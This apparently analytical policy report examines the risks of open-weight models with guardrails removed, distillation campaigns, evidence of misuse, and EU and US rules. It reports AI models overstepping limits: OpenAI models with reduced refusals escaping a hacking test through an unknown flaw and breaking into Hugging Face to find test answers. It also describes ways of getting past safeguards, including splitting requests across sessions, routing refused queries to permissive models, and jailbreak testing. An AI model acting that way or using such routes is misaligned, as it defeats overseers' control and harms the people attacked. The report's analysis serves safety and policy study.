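NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying, so that the copier gains less. Javaheri and colleagues tested a method of this type, which changes the answers of the model being copied (the teacher) to try to spoil the training of the copy (the student). The students did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning they almost caught up with students trained on normal answers, unless the changes were so severe that the teacher became very bad at the task. Even the mildest version reduced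 the teacher's performance by 10%, which few paying customers would accept.

Anthropic chose a more open method for Claude Fable 5 than secretly altering answers. When it suspects that a request is a distillation attempt, it sends the request to an older model, as it does with other blocked requests, and tells the user, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*.

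Safeguards against misuse can also prevent some copying. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. Zhipu then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its employees considered weaker. The Tribune reports that a US government centre later rated the resulting model, GLM-5.3, as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. One company's strong guardrails are therefore of limited use if a competitor sells access to a similar model with weaker ones.

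A copier can also avoid dealing with the provider by buying records of other people's conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought such records from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models, probably so it could save the conversations. The conversations may come from ordinary users, whose requests needn't look like distillation.

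### Are copied models less safe?

Kratsios wrote in his memo that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the copies, according to ASIS International. "Strip" is misleading for filters and monitoring, which a copy never had, but the copier does decide which refusals to teach. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to write politically acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid such subjects.

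A model trained on another model's answers can still have its own safeguards. GLM-5.3 evidently had some, since Anthropic removed them for its tests.

Some measurements show weaker safeguards in models that American companies say were copied from theirs. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak. Even the most resistant one answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, while American models answered 8%. But the test compared different companies, and DeepSeek may have put less work into refusal training, which would leave its models easier to misuse whether or not it had copied anything.

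Testing one model before and after distillation is more informative. DeepSeek made this possible by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1 model and publishing the result. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that these distilled models were less safe than the versions they started from. Distillation weakened the safeguards here, but R1 was fairly unsafe to begin with, and training on harmless data can weaken refusals too. A developer could repeat the refusal training afterwards. The finding also concerns authorised distillation, so the danger depends on what the developer trains on and tests, whether or not it had permission.

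### How much does copying explain?

Critics of the American companies point out that distillation is ordinary practice. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations in a long debate over what separates fraud from normal industry behaviour. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in early training of its own model. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people have accused the same American developers of training on others' work without permission. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't excuse fake accounts and stolen payment cards or affect whether the copies are safe.

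A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls, prompted by American unease about China's progress. American companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. If so, export controls on chips would look more effective than they do now.

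The US agencies go further and call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for reasoning, because a copier gains most by adding its own reinforcement learning, which takes skill and a lot of computing power. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reported that even the White House memo accepted that the copies don't match the originals' full abilities. But Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

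The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. NSA, CISA and FBI list the American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, before several of the listed models existed, though it may have used some of them for later versions of R1 and V3.

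## How much does the loss of guardrails matter in practice?

A stripped model does little harm by explaining something that any library book explains. The useful measure is marginal risk, the harm that a stripped or leaked model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, other models and existing tools. It can be written roughly as

> marginal risk = N₁ · p₁ · h₁ − N₀ · p₀ · h₀

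N is the number of people who attempt some harmful act, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage when it does. The subscript 1 means with the model, and 0 means without it. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a fraud, and the model raises their success rate from 10% to 12%. They commit 120 frauds with its help, 20 more than they would have without it. A model can also raise N by leading people to attempt acts they otherwise wouldn't have.

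Nobody has good figures for all of these quantities, so researchers measure parts of the problem, such as whether a model answers or whether people do better with it. The results also depend on the baseline. If the baseline includes every available model already stripped of its guardrails, each new one looks nearly harmless, a problem Wallace and colleagues raised about gpt-oss.

### Asking models to help terrorists

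In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests that a terrorist might make. They sent each request once and didn't rephrase it after a refusal, so a persistent user could probably get more help.

About a third of the answers gave real help with a weapon or a mass-casualty attack. In 15% of cases, the model warned about the danger and then answered anyway. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the researchers changed the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research and kept the technical content the same. Two models stripped of their guardrails complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

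The group also tested whether a search engine would have done as well. Software ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could find in a similar time. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond those results. This comparison comes closer to measuring marginal risk than a refusal rate does. However, a single answer was enough to count against a model, and the baseline didn't include other AI models.

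A larger test in October covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Open-weight and closed models scored similarly, but every model whose refusals had been removed failed. One small Llama 3.1 model scored 97 out of 100 before the removal and about 3 afterwards.

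These scores measure what a model outputs, and there is less evidence of people acting on that output. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. But its October report found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Most of the plotters may have used ordinary hosted chatbots, which NPR notes people have used to plan mass violence despite the guardrails. For some, AI added little because they would have attacked without it. An NPR story carried by Puresource News describes one person's boast in a pro-ISIS chat room of having used an "uncensored" model to research explosives.

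### Criminal use

Criminals have built a market for models without guardrails. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription service that could write malicious software. The security company Sophos found it being sold as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. *Dark AI*, by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, found that such services cost between $6 and $990 a month and that about 70% used open models retrained to produce malicious content.

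When BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models, none produced a ready-to-use attack tool. The best programs were well organised, but important parts were broken or only half worked. An experienced attacker could save time by repairing them, but a beginner wouldn't be able to get them working. The finding applies only to the models available at the time, and newer ones write much better code.

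Many criminals don't need a model with its guardrails removed. The Record reported on two "uncensored" services whose sellers had used system prompts to change how the models behaved. One ran on xAI's hosted Grok and the other on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral. ThreatDown, a security company, traced some of the most active criminal tools to mainstream AI providers. Lawfare describes a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. It also says that open-weight models can't yet run a whole campaign unaided but do speed up expert attackers.

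For now, stripped models probably add only modestly to cybercrime, because criminals can often get access to better models. They would add more if the providers of those better models became good at keeping criminals out. ThreatDown thinks criminal use is already moving offline and points to the thousands of stripped models on Hugging Face, but that count is better evidence of supply than of who uses them.

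### How far behind are open-weight models?

A model stripped of its guardrails can be only about as capable as the best open-weight model, so the gap between open-weight and hosted models limits the harm. In May, the Financial Times reported that open-weight models were generally six to 12 months behind. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that the gap in hacking ability was closing.

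One comparison suggests that open-weight models lag hosted ones by only about four months in cyber ability. *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* (Afonin, 2026) reports that US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released on 16 June 2026, to be about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by 11 February, when Axios reported on its risks in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). But the best hosted models had improved by the time GLM-5.2 came out. In July, British and American government evaluators found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

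The guardrails on a hosted model therefore keep a given ability from the public only until an open-weight model catches up. A four-month delay can be valuable in cybersecurity because companies can use the time to find and repair flaws. Anthropic had this in mind when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies at first. The delay helps much less where a defence takes years to prepare.

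### A laboratory trial with novices

Making a virus takes laboratory work as well as knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with the laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters.

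Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

The groups didn't differ significantly on any single task either, though 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

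With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but weak evidence against a modest one.

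The trial is weaker evidence about later models. The models tested often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People will also get better at using AI, so the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. However, they supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

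A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. The models often did better on their own, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. A METR post (2026) by one of the laboratory trial's senior authors notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial's novices had o3 and still mostly failed, so such test scores are a poor guide to what a beginner can do at the bench.

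Neither study tested experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and may gain more. A bigger benefit for novices also doesn't increase outbreaks proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### What a provider can see

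Anthropic considered Claude Opus 4, which the novices had used in the trial, well below the level at which it could help a skilled person with dangerous biological research. By September 2026 the company said it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. Its September report on misuse also shows how much a company can learn when a model runs on its own servers.

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. It might have contributed to a vaccine, but the work was planned for a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of biologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that hid the users'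 locations, and warned governments and other AI companies.

Anthropic disrupted the work and learned a good deal about it, but didn't stop it. The operator was back within days, and its developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them.

In another case, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judges that these gave mostly clerical help. Guardrails can therefore lower marginal risk even when the person carries on. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in these cases intended harm.

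A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, splitting the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. The filters blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the group and passed on what it knew, but by then the group had simulation tools that worked without Claude. A weapons researcher in China used Claude alongside a model on a private network, and Anthropic had no control over that second model.

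Most detailed accounts of misuse involve hosted models, partly because someone monitors how those models are used. The shortage of documented cases involving models stripped of their guardrails is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

A provider's oversight also has gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters didn't cover the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. Outside companies had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had access.

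### When guardrails stop the defenders

Guardrails can also block defenders, as they did after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from its logs, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The hosted models it tried first blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, their guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

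The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. None of the attack data or exposed passwords had to leave the company. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against guardrails on hosted models, but advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise warns security teams not to assume that their tools will accept real attack material.

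Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out. Afonin explains that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their refusals reduced and the usual filters off. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

Andrew Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, presents the episode as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. The episode supports that view, because an open-weight model did a job that hosted models had refused. But it also shows what leading models can do without guardrails, which is a reason to worry about future models of similar ability whose guardrails have been stripped. GLM-5.2 was useful to the defenders because it would work with attack code, which the US evaluators had listed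 as a safety concern.

### Trusted access

AI companies' main answer to this problem is trusted access. The provider checks who an applicant is, where they work and what they need the model for, then relaxes particular filters for that person or organisation. Because the model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can still keep records and withdraw the permission. Anthropic's verification programmes for Mythos work this way.

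Anthropic's cases help explain why a filter alone isn't enough. Two researchers in its September report were redesigning toxins or cataloguing venoms, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Their requests mostly passed the biology filter, which Anthropic had designed to keep novices away from known weapons. A stricter filter would have blocked medical research as well. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, wants to reserve models capable of such work for trusted researchers.

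Deciding whom to trust is difficult, because several of the people Anthropic banned were working scientists at real institutions. A company under attack also can't wait days for approval, so it would have to join a programme beforehand. Even then, it would be sending data about the attack to someone else's servers, which Hugging Face was glad to avoid.

People can also turn to another model when one refuses their request. SC Media reports that a new company sells access to models stripped of their guardrails, including a version of GLM-5.3, through an ordinary web browser. The company says it wants to help defenders imitate attackers, but it hasn't yet introduced robust identity checks. Customers of such services can use a large stripped model without owning the hardware to run it.

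### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, shortly after Kimi K3 appeared, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter defending open-weight models. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and CBS News counted more than 70 signatories. By 3 August there were over 270.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers can't control weights after releasing them, but argues that open weights are still worth the risk because schools, hospitals and small companies can adapt a good model without paying a leading developer for every task, and can keep their data to themselves. It adds that if only a few companies control advanced AI, a flaw or break-in at one of them affects everyone who depends on it. It also argues that defenders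 need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find weaknesses a developer has missed.

Considerable evidence supports the last point. Arditi and colleagues needed the weights to learn how refusal works, and other researchers needed them to test defences against tampering. Many signatories also have a financial interest, since they sell the chips, computing services or software that people use with open models.

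Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He rejected accusations that the company wanted to protect its closed models from competition, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. In the statement, he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also opposed barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, arguing that the terrorists and criminals who might misuse the models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

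Amodei disagreed with the letter about who gains most from wide access to powerful models. He thinks a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He accepts that the requirement would have to apply worldwide, including in China, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

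The letter is most convincing about cybersecurity, where Hugging Face's experience supports it and companies can often fix flaws soon after finding them. It doesn't discuss biology, where Amodei's argument is strongest, although the evidence that current models could help an attacker that much is still incomplete. The two sides also disagree about how much proof to wait for. The letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for hosted models but risky for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after they cause serious harm.

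## What do laws, regulators and hosting platforms require?

Most of the rules in force in December 2026 apply to the company that trains a model, and they work best before it publishes the weights. Few apply to the person who removes a model's refusals or to the website that distributes the modified model. The table lists the main rules.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | What it can do once weights are public |
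|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August | Developers, and people who retrain a model on a very large scale | Fine the developer and stop it distributing the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of the largest models | Penalise a developer that hid or misstated the risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Much the same as California's law |
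| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force | Federal agencies, and developers that volunteer | Direct prosecutors towards people who use AI to break into computers |
| Order against DeepSeek | In force | Federal civilian agencies | Keep DeepSeek's models out of those agencies' systems |
| Hugging Face's content policy | In force | People who upload to the site | Remove a model from that site |

### The European Union

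The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to demand documents, test models, impose fines and order developers to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

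In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI, but it did not change these dates. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Those models include Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, the two in the Financial Times test. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the cutoff, so it does not get the extra time.

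The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and adequately protect the models and the computers that hold them. A company that publishes its weights under a free and open licence can normally skip some of the Act's technical paperwork. If the model has systemic risk, the company loses that exemption and must run the same tests and file the same reports as the developer of a closed model.

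The Act doesn't define adequate protection. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that gives more detail, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, so it had to show compliance another way. Companies that sign must decide which attackers their security should stop, including outsiders and their own staff, and must protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them.

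The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already available for download. This is reasonable up to a point, since a thief has little reason to steal a model worse than a free one. But as open-weight models improve, the exemption covers more hosted models. A model can also be weaker overall but better at one dangerous task, so a developer that relied on a general comparison could leave weights worth stealing unprotected.

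Developers that follow the code must also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the theft of weights, within five days. They must report a theft even if nobody has yet used the weights to hurt anyone.

CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for products whose maker developed the underlying model. Anthropic makes both Claude and the filters around it, so one regulator can examine how they work together. The AI Office doesn't have sole responsibility under this rule when a company builds a chatbot on an open-weight model that another company developed.

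The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model. The developer of a hosted model could comply by switching it off, but an open-weight developer could only take down its own download page and stop offering the model to customers.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

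The large developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company could comply by honestly describing weak security. But it must follow what it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can withhold details that would help an attacker if it describes, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

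The law doesn't define "unreleased". The word clearly excludes weights that anyone can download, and it presumably covers the weights of a hosted model such as Claude, which customers use but never receive. A company might argue that it released the model when it opened the service, but a court would have good reason to reject that argument because it would leave the most valuable weights outside the rule.

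Publishing weights counts as deploying a model under SB 53, because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. An open-weight developer above the law's thresholds must therefore publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases the weights. The law doesn't require developers to test a version with the refusals removed, but it covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of a catastrophe. So many people have removed refusals from models that a developer would struggle to argue this was unforeseeable.

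SB 53 also deals with part of the baseline problem that Wallace and colleagues raised about gpt-oss. A developer can leave out the risk from information that people could already find in much the same form in a textbook or any other source except an AI model of this general type. It therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's model that gives the same dangerous answer, so successive releases can't keep lowering the standard in that way.

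The law is weaker on smaller developers. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish basic information about it and report incidents, but the law's penalties apply only to large developers. The threshold also counts the calculations a developer used for its own training, so it could miss a distilled model that gained much of its ability from the answers of another company's model. California's legislators expected some of these limits to become outdated, so they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. They also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might eventually need a separate law.

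### Which incidents California must hear about

A developer must report the theft or alteration of its model weights to California's Office of Emergency Services only if the incident results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied a leading company's weights and kept them on a private server, the company wouldn't have to tell the state. A report made after the theft caused an injury would be much less useful as a warning.

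The law lists three other kinds of incident. The first is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The second is a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The reports stay confidential, but the state will publish anonymous totals every year from 2027.

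These definitions did not cover OpenAI's accident in July 2026. Its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, but nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI didn't have to report it, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

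That second reason is less certain. The exclusion applies only to deception, and only during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and the models weren't supposed to leave the test environment. Someone could argue that their escape used deceptive techniques against OpenAI's own controls and should have counted. But a prosecutor would also have to show that the incident materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to prove when the victim stopped the break-in.

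OpenAI announced the incident anyway and told law enforcement about it, but the gap could let other incidents go unreported. KQED notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers to have disclosed that their models escaped containment. Others may have had escapes they didn't disclose. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but doesn't think the work is finished. Legislators had softened the bill after industry objections.

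### New York's RAISE Act

New York came close to requiring much earlier warnings. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have required reports of the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that such an event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. That version also covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, and the failure of controls meant to stop people from modifying it. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July incident under those terms.

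Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, largely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's wording on the protection of unreleased weights and the theft of weights, so a theft will count only if it leads to death or injury. Developers don't have to comply until the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

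New York will be stricter. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, instead of within 15 days. The maximum penalty will rise to $3 million for violations after the first. Large developers will also have to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and help pay for it.

That office can write further rules, including ones that require more reporting. It might be able to ask for some of the information legislators removed from the original act, such as notice of a theft that hasn't hurt anyone. Companies would probably object that the legislature deliberately dropped the wider definition.

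### Federal policy on weights

The US government has changed its approach to weights several times. In 2024 NTIA, the telecommunications agency, concluded that there wasn't yet enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule requiring licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The rule didn't cover published weights, which anyone abroad could download. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

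President Trump signed his main order on advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It asks agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

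Early access could help with an open-weight model by giving officials time to warn software companies about flaws before everyone received the weights. But developers can decline, and the order explicitly does not require them to get a licence or permission before publishing a model.

In practice the government has gone further than that wording suggests. For example, it put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a jailbreak. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as amounting to approval before release. It also reports that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors can check the security around a closed model for as long as the developer keeps the model, but they lose most of their influence over an open-weight model on the day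 it is released.

### Limits on Chinese open-weight models

In April 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

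The committees' report, published on 20 November, made 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees want the government to bar Chinese models from its own systems and from work on federal contracts, and to remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Airbnb told the committees that it used Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, which had built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, plans to explore phasing out Chinese models.

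These recommendations are not yet binding. They would extend a Department of Homeland Security order, made public in October, that already bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. Rules like this can still work after the weights are public, because they apply to organisations the government can inspect or refuse to pay. They have little effect on criminals who run a model with its guardrails removed, because those criminals don't depend on federal contracts.

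The chairmen's proposals also depend on where a developer is based. They would keep an unaltered Chinese model out of a government office but have no effect on a copy of Google's Gemma with its guardrails removed. The chairmen are mainly worried about espionage, dependence on China and the distillation of American models, and rules about a model's origin address those worries better than they address the removal of guardrails.

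A complete ban would be harder to defend in court. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks banning freely downloadable models could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security suggested instead setting purchasing rules and publishing findings about the models' security risks. Remler also thought the administration might worry about harming start-ups that rely on Chinese models.

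The committees found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance. They therefore recommended a national programme to give American open-weight developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If such programmes succeed, companies will have less reason to use Chinese models, but there will also be more capable weights whose safeguards people can remove.

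### Bills before Congress

Senators criticised Meta over LLaMA in 2023, but none of the main bills to regulate leading models had become law by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues consider three of them serious: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

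Giving a regulator the power to block a release suits open-weight models better than most rules do, because the regulator can act while the developer still has the only copy. The regulator, like the developer, would need to test a version of the model with its refusals removed. It would not have comparable control over a foreign developer that published its weights from abroad.

After OpenAI's accident in July, members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, reports Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. According to Benedetto and Lewis (2026) in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, certain developers would have to keep the ability to shut down covered systems. Developers can't shut down a model that other people have downloaded, so applying the requirement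 to an open-weight model would effectively prohibit its release.

The bills have also differed on whether to override state AI laws. A Senate draft in September included a provision to override them, along with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). At that time, the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the laws on leading models in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do MONITOR and the SAFE AI draft. If one of these bills passes in its current form, a developer could therefore have to report the same theft to several governments.

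Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what the new majorities will do about AI. States may act sooner, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

### What Hugging Face removes and keeps

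Most people who want a model with its refusals removed get it from a website, so the website's rules affect them more directly than any of these laws. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Under the policy, removing a model's refusals isn't proof that someone designed it for those purposes.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found in November that the site still carried another stripped GLM-5.3 by the same maker, which people could download after accepting some conditions. The maker also offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Other uploaders openly advertised models for offensive hacking, and the makers of one said it had produced working ransomware in their tests.

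Hugging Face didn't explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and kept the others. A rule based on a model's purpose is hard to apply, because professional testers also use attack tools, with their clients' permission. The maker of a stripped model can also evade such a rule by deleting the word "offensive" from the model's page, without changing what the model does. But such edits can't explain why models that still had these descriptions were online a month later.

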